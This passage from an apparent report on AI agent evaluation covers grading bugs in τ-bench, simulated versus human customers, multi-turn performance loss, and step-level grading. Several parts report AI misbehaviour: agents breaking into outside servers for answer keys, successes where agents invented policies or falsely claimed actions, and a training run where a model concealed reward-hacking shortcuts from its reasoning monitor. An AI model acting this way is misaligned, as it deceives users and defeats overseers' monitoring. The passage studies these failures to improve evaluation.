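When Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, the success rate fell to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first with 73.1%, although its lead over Qwen3.8-Max was too small to be certain. τ-bench's own software isn't affected, because it uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen suggests grading the same finished run twice and requiring the same verdict, which would have exposed the problem.

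Chen also tested whether the language of the harness affects the result. In the English version of the shop, 9.8% of one agent's runs collapsed into a series of almost empty replies. Chen translated the agent's policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese one at a time, in 3,240 further runs. With only the tool descriptions in Chinese, the collapse rate fell to 0.65% and success rose by 9.6 points. Translating all three raised success by 5.6 points. Chen ran the English version earlier, so a change to the model in the meantime could explain part of the difference.

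The simulated user's language had no consistent effect. When the user wrote in Chinese instead of English, the same agent's collapse rate rose from 6.5% to 13.1% in the shop but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline. Language is only one way the choice of simulated user can change an agent's score.

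## Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Testing a conversational agent requires someone to play the customer. People are slow and expensive, so benchmark makers usually use either a recording of an earlier conversation or, as in τ-bench and τ²-bench, a second model that simulates the user. With a simulated user, the agent's score depends partly on how the second model behaves. In 2026, two groups of researchers compared simulated customers with people on the same tasks.

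### Recorded conversations

In a recorded test, the agent receives the opening of a finished conversation and writes the next reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable habits such as flattery, uses this method for longer conversations. At every turn, the model gets the real conversation up to the user's latest message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges its reply against a list of checks. The method suits this purpose because a judge can recognise flattery without knowing what the user would have written next.

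A recorded test suits agents much less well, because each turn starts from the original transcript, whatever the agent did in the turn before. Suppose someone turned Yusuf Rossi's conversation with the shop into such a test. An agent might ask him to name every item before it exchanged anything, as the policy requires, but in the transcript for the next turn, nobody would have asked him that and he would have mentioned only the keyboard. If an agent cancelled his order by mistake, the order would be intact again one turn later.

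A model's earlier replies can have a large effect on its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which a model invented a detail early on, carried it through several turns and ended with a wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose by less than six points, but about a quarter of the results changed, though some of those changes will be due to chance.

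This experiment also relied on recorded user messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might have written something else if the model had replied differently.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by putting the whole request in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models score as well when the user reveals the same request bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. The instructions covered code, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, captions and summaries.

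One instruction is a math problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours and then have to change its answer.

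Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each form. On average, they scored 39% lower on the split instructions than on the originals. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the shards as a list in one message, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Most models could still do the tasks, but much less dependably. Their best attempts got only moderately worse, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

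The split version even gave the models an advantage. Laban and colleagues explain in the version of their paper published in 2026 that a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when given the complete instruction.

Newer models still do worse in conversation, though the size of the loss depends on the test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li and colleagues used the same split instructions with five models and found losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 points for the small Qwen3-14B.

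*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop. Eight models averaged 91.7% on 414 complete requests and 55.4% on the same requests given in pieces. Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points when the user suggested a change and then rejected it. In one example, a customer buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to keep four. The correct total stays the same, but models sometimes used the rejected number.

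The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% may partly come from the test itself. Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, so a model gets no credit for a correct answer it gave earlier. On the database tasks, five models of different strength all solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 split requests, although each had solved at least 92% of the complete ones. Such similar scores would be surprising if the failures reflected the models' abilities, which suggests that something in these tasks or their scoring caused failures in all five. On the code tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only three points each.

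These tests mostly involve models that write an answer. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that they scored 2 to 16 points higher on a user's opening request than on the second follow-up. The longer conversation may not explain the whole difference, because the judge doesn't see the tool results from earlier requests and may not recognise information that the agent correctly reused.

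Training can reduce the loss in performance when a request is split across messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a split request as they would answer the complete one, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced the loss by having another component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. They attribute the loss to miscommunication between user and model, not to a lack of ability. Whatever the cause, a score on complete requests is a poor guide to how an agent will do with a customer who explains things gradually.

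### How a simulated user works

A simulated user has to decide what to reveal, when to reveal it and when to stop. In Laban and colleagues' test, the small model GPT-4o-mini made the first two decisions. It received the full list of shards and the conversation so far, picked the shard that fitted best, and reworded it as a natural message. It could answer the tested model's questions with the relevant shard, but it never revealed more than one per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or no shards were left. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulator or the other automatic components in fewer than 5%.

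The simulated customers in τ-bench have more freedom, because their hidden instructions are a short prose passage rather than a list of facts to release one at a time. In τ²-bench, standing rules also require the simulator to wait until the agent asks for information, make nothing up, and continue until it has achieved its goal. The simulator decides when it has achieved that goal, so it can end the conversation too early or accept an outcome its instructions rule out.

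τ²-bench also gives the simulated user tools of its own. In the telephone tasks, for example, the agent can't switch off aeroplane mode on the customer's phone. It has to ask the customer to do so, and the simulator then calls a tool that changes the phone's state and tells the agent what happened. This tests whether an agent can guide someone through a repair, which it never has to do in τ-bench, where only the agent can change anything.

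It also means that a mistake by the simulator can directly affect the end state. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a run in which the simulated customer said it was turning off aeroplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in aeroplane mode. The agent still passed that task, but on another task the same mistake could make an agent fail even though its instructions were correct.

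### Success with people and with models

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A company that updated its simulated user between two tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in its agent.

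They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant carried out four of 18 shop tasks by chatting with the GPT-4o agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent had succeeded four times on a version of Yusuf Rossi's exchange that used a code in place of his name.

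The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants and 50% of those with the simulated customer. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five runs with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

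To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulated customer at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For the American participants, E was 15.1 points.

Part of this error comes from the choice of tasks. An agent with a one-in-five chance of succeeding at a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. When the tasks are run again, even with the same simulated customer, the agent will therefore tend to do better on those picked because it always failed and worse on those picked because it always succeeded.

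This can't explain the differences between groups of participants, because they all worked from the same 18 tasks. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. E was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that the wording of their messages caused the gap.

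Success rates in the other three countries, where all participants were between 18 and 34, ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulated customer still predicted some groups better than others. E was 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English, and 18.9 points for Indian participants and for young speakers of African American Vernacular English.

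Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures with the simulated customer but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of failures with the simulated customer and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who studies only simulated failures may therefore spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

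But the participants weren't real customers either. They were following written instructions, and people are more likely to forget an item in a set of instructions than a new thermostat they actually want. The 45.2% may therefore be lower than the agent's success rate with real customers.

### How simulated customers behave

The second comparison is larger and covers behaviour in more detail. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, producing three human conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent.

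People wrote much shorter and blunter messages. These figures compare them with GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages that… | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight and revealed details only when the agent asked for them. When the agent made mistakes, people repeated themselves or complained, but GPT-4o tended to apologise and suggest something else.

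All this made the agent's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Its rate was lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write like people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because these models were bad at following their instructions. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

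To compare the simulators overall, Zhou and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they took its rate among people, H, and among the simulated customers, M, and calculated

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

This is 100 when the rates are equal and about 48 for GPT-4o's politeness. The overall score averages the scores for four groups of behaviours, the match in success rates, and the match in how people and simulators rated the agent. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 71.2.

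Simple changes to the simulator's instructions didn't solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, which was closer to how people behaved. But it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, the simulated results became a better guide to Indian and Kenyan participants but a worse one to Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

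### Ratings and the binary reward

Zhou and colleagues also asked each participant to rate the agent after the conversation, and had the models fill in the same survey. They examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail and found that it rated the experience of dealing with the agent much higher than people did. On a three-step scale for how human the agent seemed, its average rating was 1.11 steps higher. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

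The participants' ratings had little connection with the reward, the score of 0 or 1 that τ-bench's grader gives each run. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that got a 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that got a 1. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

Some of the zeros were probably undeserved, since nearly half of the airline tasks have known faults. But participants' satisfaction doesn't establish that 70.6% of the zeros were false fails. Participants couldn't inspect the database, so they might have been satisfied with an agent that charged the wrong card. They could also have left out part of the request and still felt that the agent had done what they asked.

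Some runs with a reward of 1 got low ratings because the agent correctly refused a request and the customer left without what they wanted. The survey let participants answer that the agent had failed because of a policy that it had clearly explained. Of the conversations they put in this group, 81% had a reward of 1. The reward doesn't distinguish these refusals from a completed booking, or show whether the customer had to repeat their order number three times.

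### Keeping to the instructions

UserProxyBench measures whether the simulated user obeys the benchmark's own instructions, not whether it resembles a person. Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, including a newer banking section, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of criteria for each task, based on the simulator's hidden instructions and standing rules. A second model checked the lists, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations.

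A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator meets every criterion. If fᵢ is 1 for a faithful conversation and 0 otherwise, the simulator's score over N conversations is

UFS = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N,

where UFS stands for User Fidelity Score. The standard is strict because there are 5.7 criteria per task on average. A simulator that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 84%. The seven simulators scored between 59.9% and 86.4%.

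The agent's average reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulator broke its instructions at least once, most often by giving information too early. One simulated customer opened with a name and telephone number before the agent had asked for either. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, so the reward barely reflects it. But in successful conversations where this happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call, which made the test slightly easier.

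A simulator that abandoned its goal did far more damage, lowering the agent's success rate by 51.5 points on average. The reference answer was written for a customer who follows the hidden instructions. If a simulated Yusuf Rossi accepted the keyboard with the white backlight despite those instructions, the benchmark would wrongly fail an agent that ordered it for him.

A simulated customer could get full marks for following its rules while writing long, courteous messages that few real customers would type. Real customers sometimes volunteer a phone number at once, forget a request or change their minds, all of which would break the rules. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers reveal more at the start than people do, so having them reveal less at first would make them both more realistic and better at following the rules. But having them forget requests, as people do, would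 make the fixed reference wrong more often.

Jain and Sandhu used the same model to write the criteria and to grade the conversations, and one person checked a small sample. A mechanical check on the telephone tasks suggests that the grader misses some breaches. In 54 of 658 conversations, the simulator failed to take an action that the task required, but 23 of those 54 passed every criterion.

### What simulation is good enough for

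The main argument for simulated users is that they save money and time. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would need about 26 hours to complete the 165 tasks of τ-bench once, and a measure such as pass^8 requires at least eight attempts at every task. Developers can't recruit people to test every new version of an agent.

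Simulation also lets researchers keep the customer the same while they change something else. Laban and colleagues compared how models behave with complete and split instructions. That comparison didn't need a lifelike user, and they say their conversations don't represent real ones. But repeating the comparison later requires the same simulator, and companies withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Yao and colleagues had used in the original τ-bench paper, but it was no longer available. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

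A simulator may also predict success rates reasonably well even if it doesn't write like a person. Zhou and colleagues calculated a version of E for each of their simulators. They grouped tasks by the agent's average success with all the simulators, which makes the result less sensitive to a few lucky runs. E was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 8.1 when they compared the groups of human participants with one another. By this measure, GPT-4o predicted the agent's success with a group of people almost as well as another group of people did, despite its politeness and long sentences.

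Most leaderboard readers want to know which agents are better, but neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents in the right order. Each had people talk to only one agent, GPT-4o in Seshadri and colleagues' study and GPT-5.2 in Zhou and colleagues'. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, the order would stay the same. But an agent that is good at drawing out missing details gains little from a customer who volunteers them, so it might overtake its rivals when the customers are people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

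## Should the steps be graded as well as the result?

τ-bench's grader checks only how the conversation ended, no matter who plays the customer. The run with the customer Yusuf Rossi scored 0, and it would have scored the same if the agent had never found his order. A reader needs the full record to see that the agent did well until it made the first exchange without reminding him to name every item he wanted to exchange.

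Process grading scores this record, either alongside the end state or instead of it. Developers want it partly because different failures need different fixes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of agents that operate a desktop computer, whose typing errors need a different fix from their misplaced clicks. They also argue for partial credit, because an agent that fails at the ninth stage of a task may produce no more of the finished file than one that fails at the first.

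An agent can also reach the right result by luck or by breaking the rules. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct final answer may hide faulty reasoning, and that an agent may recover well from errors in a run that still fails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organisations' servers to get answer keys. A grader that compared only answers would have given such a run full marks.

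The strictest method of process grading prescribes which tool calls the agent must make, while the loosest has a judge decide whether each step made sense.

### Matching the agent's calls to a list

Trajectory matching compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, a guide for developers, and other Google Cloud material define five scores:

- **Exact match** is 1 if the run contains the same calls as the reference, in the same order, and no others.
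- **In-order match** is 1 if the run contains every reference call in the right order. Extra calls are allowed.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the run contains every reference call in any order. Extra calls are allowed here too.
- **Precision** is the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that appear in the run.

The reference for a product exchange might have four steps, in order: find the customer (A), open the order (B), check which models are in stock (C) and make the exchange (D). Suppose an agent checks the stock before it opens the order, and also reads the customer's profile (E). Its run is then A, C, B, E, D.

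| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | The order differs, and E is extra |
| In-order match | 0 | C comes before B |
| Any-order match | 1 | A, B, C and D all appear |
| Precision | 4/5 = 0.8 | Four of the run's five calls are in the reference |
| Recall | 4/4 = 1 | The run contains all four reference calls |

The customer gets the right item, so a benchmark that used either zero as its verdict would wrongly fail the agent. The more tolerant scores could wrongly pass one. If E cancelled another of the customer's orders, all five scores would stay the same, because they count calls regardless of what the calls do.

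Matching works well when the order of steps matters, as when a bank must confirm a customer's identity before revealing a balance. The documentation for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, recommends it for workflows that require particular calls in a particular order, and for checking that an update has not changed an agent's behaviour on established cases.

Most tasks don't require a fixed sequence of steps. Yehudai and colleagues object that agents vary from run to run and that many tasks have several valid solutions, which makes an optimal trajectory hard to define. The number of valid routes also grows quickly with the number of independent steps. If a task needs five look-ups and none depends on another, an agent can make them in 5! = 120 orders. Exact match accepts only one, while any-order match accepts all 120 but still fails an agent that gets the same information from a tool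 the annotator didn't think of.

### Credit for milestones

A milestone is an intermediate condition that earns credit before the agent finishes the task. Milestones leave the agent more freedom than a list of calls, because it can use any calls that meet the condition.

Two benchmarks from 2024 illustrate the basic designs. AgentBoard reports a progress rate between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, an agent that has reached m of a task's M milestones has a progress rate of m/M. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm, where agents browse internal websites, write code and send messages to colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and the score is

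½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × F,

where F is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 8 points out of 10 therefore scores 0.4, while one that earns all 10 scores 1. Holding back half the marks reflects a judgement that nearly finished work is often worth much less than finished work.

Yusuf Rossi's case shows how partial credit can mislead. With one milestone for each item, the agent would have a progress rate of ½ for exchanging the keyboard. But that exchange was the mistake, because it ruled out the second exchange. An agent that asked for the full list and then ran out of time would have a progress rate of 0, although it would have left Rossi better off. The benchmark's makers could add a milestone for reminding the customer to name every item, but they would have to foresee the problem and would again be prescribing a step.

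OSWorld-Pro is a recent and much more detailed example, with 2,814 subgoals across 305 desktop tasks, an average of 9.2 per task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took the idea partly from tests of mathematical reasoning based on finding the first wrong step in a solution. They graded subgoals instead because desktop tasks often have several solutions. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split each task into subgoals and named the application needed for each, and people then checked and corrected the lists.

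The benchmark includes only tasks in which an agent has to finish the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones, so the number of completed subgoals shows how far the agent got. The drawback is that the benchmark leaves out tasks whose parts an agent could do in any order.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The change in grading method can't explain that gap by itself, because the new tasks are also more demanding and use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34. Records of individual steps show that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to them, which neither score reflects.

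Few benchmarks offer this much detail. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, sorted 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 by how often they grade a run:

| When the benchmark grades | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end of the run | 30 | SWE-bench, GAIA, OSWorld, τ-bench, τ²-bench |
| At milestones | 10 | AgentBoard, TheAgentCompany, PaperBench |
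| At every turn | 4 | Mind2Web, API-Bank, Agent-as-a-Judge |

Oh and colleagues call the first group "trajectory-level", meaning that the whole run gets one verdict, not that its steps are compared with a reference. Their sample isn't exhaustive and consists mainly of benchmarks for text-based agents. They say turn-level grading is scarce because it is laborious and expensive. A run can easily exceed a hundred steps, and even a person may need a couple of hours to understand a task's rules.

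### Judging each step

A judge can assess a step without a list of expected calls. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge and colleagues gave this job to another agent, which can look through the files the first agent produced and check the task's requirements one by one. Some commercial tools now offer a simpler version. Yehudai and colleagues describe one from the company Galileo that scores whether each step advances the user's goal. They also say that judges built for one kind of task are hard to apply to others, while general-purpose judges lack clear guarantees of quality.

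The natural test is to compare a judge's decisions with people's, but people don't always agree about steps either. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled each step of runs from four agent benchmarks. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance. The experts were less consistent on interactive, tool-using tasks such as those from GAIA and τ²-bench, where it was often unclear whether a step was right.

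OSWorld-Pro provides the most detailed comparison between people and a model judge. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same runs independently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then had several models do the same job. This table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort:

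| Question about the step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The figures are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. They weight the "yes" and "no" classes equally, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

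The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising that an agent had reached a subgoal. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for people. It was much worse at deciding whether a step had helped. On this evidence, a model can do most of the checking of subgoals, but it is far less reliable at grading individual steps.

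The judge was also too optimistic. It labelled subgoals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%. The same model without any reasoning did so in 9.7% of cases, so reasoning made the problem worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these judgments are partly a matter of opinion. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say the step was or wasn't progress.

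Smaller studies report a wide range of agreement. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns on four aspects each. Its kappa with the averaged scores of three people was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the people themselves. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives values between 0.84 and 0.92 for judgements about subgoals. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, a judge that assessed each step reached only 0.51 to 0.61. It agreed with people less than a judge that read the whole run did, mainly because it was more lenient.

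These values aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and scales. ClawTrack gave its judge and its annotators the same criteria, written for each task. High agreement there shows that a model can apply detailed criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria allow for every good way to complete the task.

### Successful runs that broke a rule

Judges of this kind make it possible to count the runs that got full marks in an improper way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then read each conversation along with the policy and the reference solution. Cao and colleagues called a success "corrupt" if it failed any of six checks:

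- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly to the customer.
- It had really done what it claimed to have done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated preferences.
- It answered the customer's direct questions or explained why it couldn't.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Counting corrupt runs as failures had an even larger effect on reliability, lowering the agents' pass^4 from a range of 18% to 58% to a range of 2% to 24%. It also changed the ranking of the models.

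Several of these failures would matter to a real customer. An agent can invent a refund rule, or claim to have sent a request it never sent, and still leave the database as the reference requires. The checks catch these false passes, which τ-bench can't detect.

But a run has to pass all six, so the judge's own mistakes add up. If each check wrongly failed 5% of clean runs, independently of the others, the judge would call

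1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

of clean successes corrupt. That is close to the lowest rate in the study, although nowhere near the highest. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations along with those of its rivals. Cao and colleagues read 131 of the corrupt cases themselves, and found faults in the benchmark as well as in the agents. Some task definitions left out legitimate routes, for example, and some agents succeeded only because of a quirk in the simulated customer's behaviour.

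*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar rate for τ²-bench. Its system, AgentPex, checks whether an agent followed the procedures it was given. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. One common violation was purely formal and would not have left any customer worse off. In 128 of 140 runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade.

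The 83% therefore measures rule-breaking rather than the quality of service. A software team might care about the format of a message because a mixed message could confuse another program, but an airline would care far more about a cancellation without consent. A score that counts each as one violation doesn't help either of them much. The benchmark's makers have to decide which violations should turn a success into a failure and which should only be reported.

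### Cost and unexpected routes

People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling OSWorld-Pro, or over 16 hours per task. Using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort as the judge was far cheaper, at about $250 for the whole set, or roughly 80 cents per task. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 5 cents per task but scored only 52.8 for recognising progress.

Preparing the test takes work that the price of the judge doesn't include. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had to send the judge up to hundreds of screenshots in one request. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests. The others returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the text. Someone must also decide what to measure. Zhou, Woo and colleagues tested whether coding assistants could write the evaluation for an agent from its code and the records of its runs. Without specialist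 guidance, the assistants produced more than twelve measures per agent and favoured measures such as delay and word count over whether the agent had succeeded. Some planned a careful assessment of meaning but wrote code that counted keywords. With written guidance and reusable code, the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt rose from 17.5% to 65%.

Even a well-funded process grader can penalise a good approach that nobody expected. Oh and colleagues note that a single intermediate step often has several valid actions, so grading steps raises the same problem of multiple correct answers as grading results. OSWorld-Pro's subgoals each name an application, so an agent that did the same work in another program might not get credit. A judge without a list of subgoals can be more flexible, but it may mistake an indirect approach for wasted effort until the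 approach succeeds, and recognising progress is one of the things GPT-5.6 Sol did worst.

Reading the steps can also work in an agent's favour. When Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a ticket so that it could change the flights, a judge that checked each step against the airline's written policy might have approved them all. The judge would still have had to decide whether the steps together defeated the purpose of the rule.

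Forbidding a step is usually safer than requiring one. The rule "never issue a return without the customer's consent" excludes very few good runs, whereas a rule that the agent must open the order before it checks the stock excludes many. A benchmark can grade runs on their end state, fail any in which the agent did something clearly prohibited, and use milestones and step judgements to find out why runs failed. This approach gives up some partial credit but avoids failing an agent merely for working in an unfamiliar way.

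### Grading what the agent writes to itself

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can reveal things that their actions don't. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered details of a Django task. A judge might therefore be tempted to deduct points when an agent writes that it plans to take a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs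 of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number. It would have mentioned about 89 of them and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Anyone who relied on the wording of the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

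In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from only two runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Grading doesn't change a model by itself, so the danger arises only when developers train the model on the scores or keep choosing the versions that score best. Penalising actions carries less of this risk, because an agent must call the tool to cancel a booking, whatever it writes beforehand. A judge can still read the reasoning to find out why a run failed, as long as nothing written there lowers the agent's score.

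Even without such penalties, reasoning may become less useful to graders. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, because they can solve more problems without writing anything down and have more control over what they write. However, Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes making reasoning easier to monitor by rewarding models when it is informative about their own output, without any judge looking for bad behaviour. This worked in all three models where earlier training had made reasoning harder to monitor, including one trained to evade a monitor.

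## Can judges and rubrics replace a fixed reference?

A grader can check the database to see whether a refund was made, but a market report has no such end state to check. Two good reports on the same question can recommend different things and cite different sources. Because the grader has to judge whether a report is good enough rather than whether it matches a reference, someone must decide how to measure quality and where to set the pass mark.

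Evaluators replace a fixed reference in three main ways. They write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria; they have a model judge score the work; or they compare the work with a human professional's. With the third method, the agent passes if its result is at least as good as the one a client paid the professional to produce. Many benchmarks combine these methods, often by having a model judge apply a rubric.

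### A small rubric

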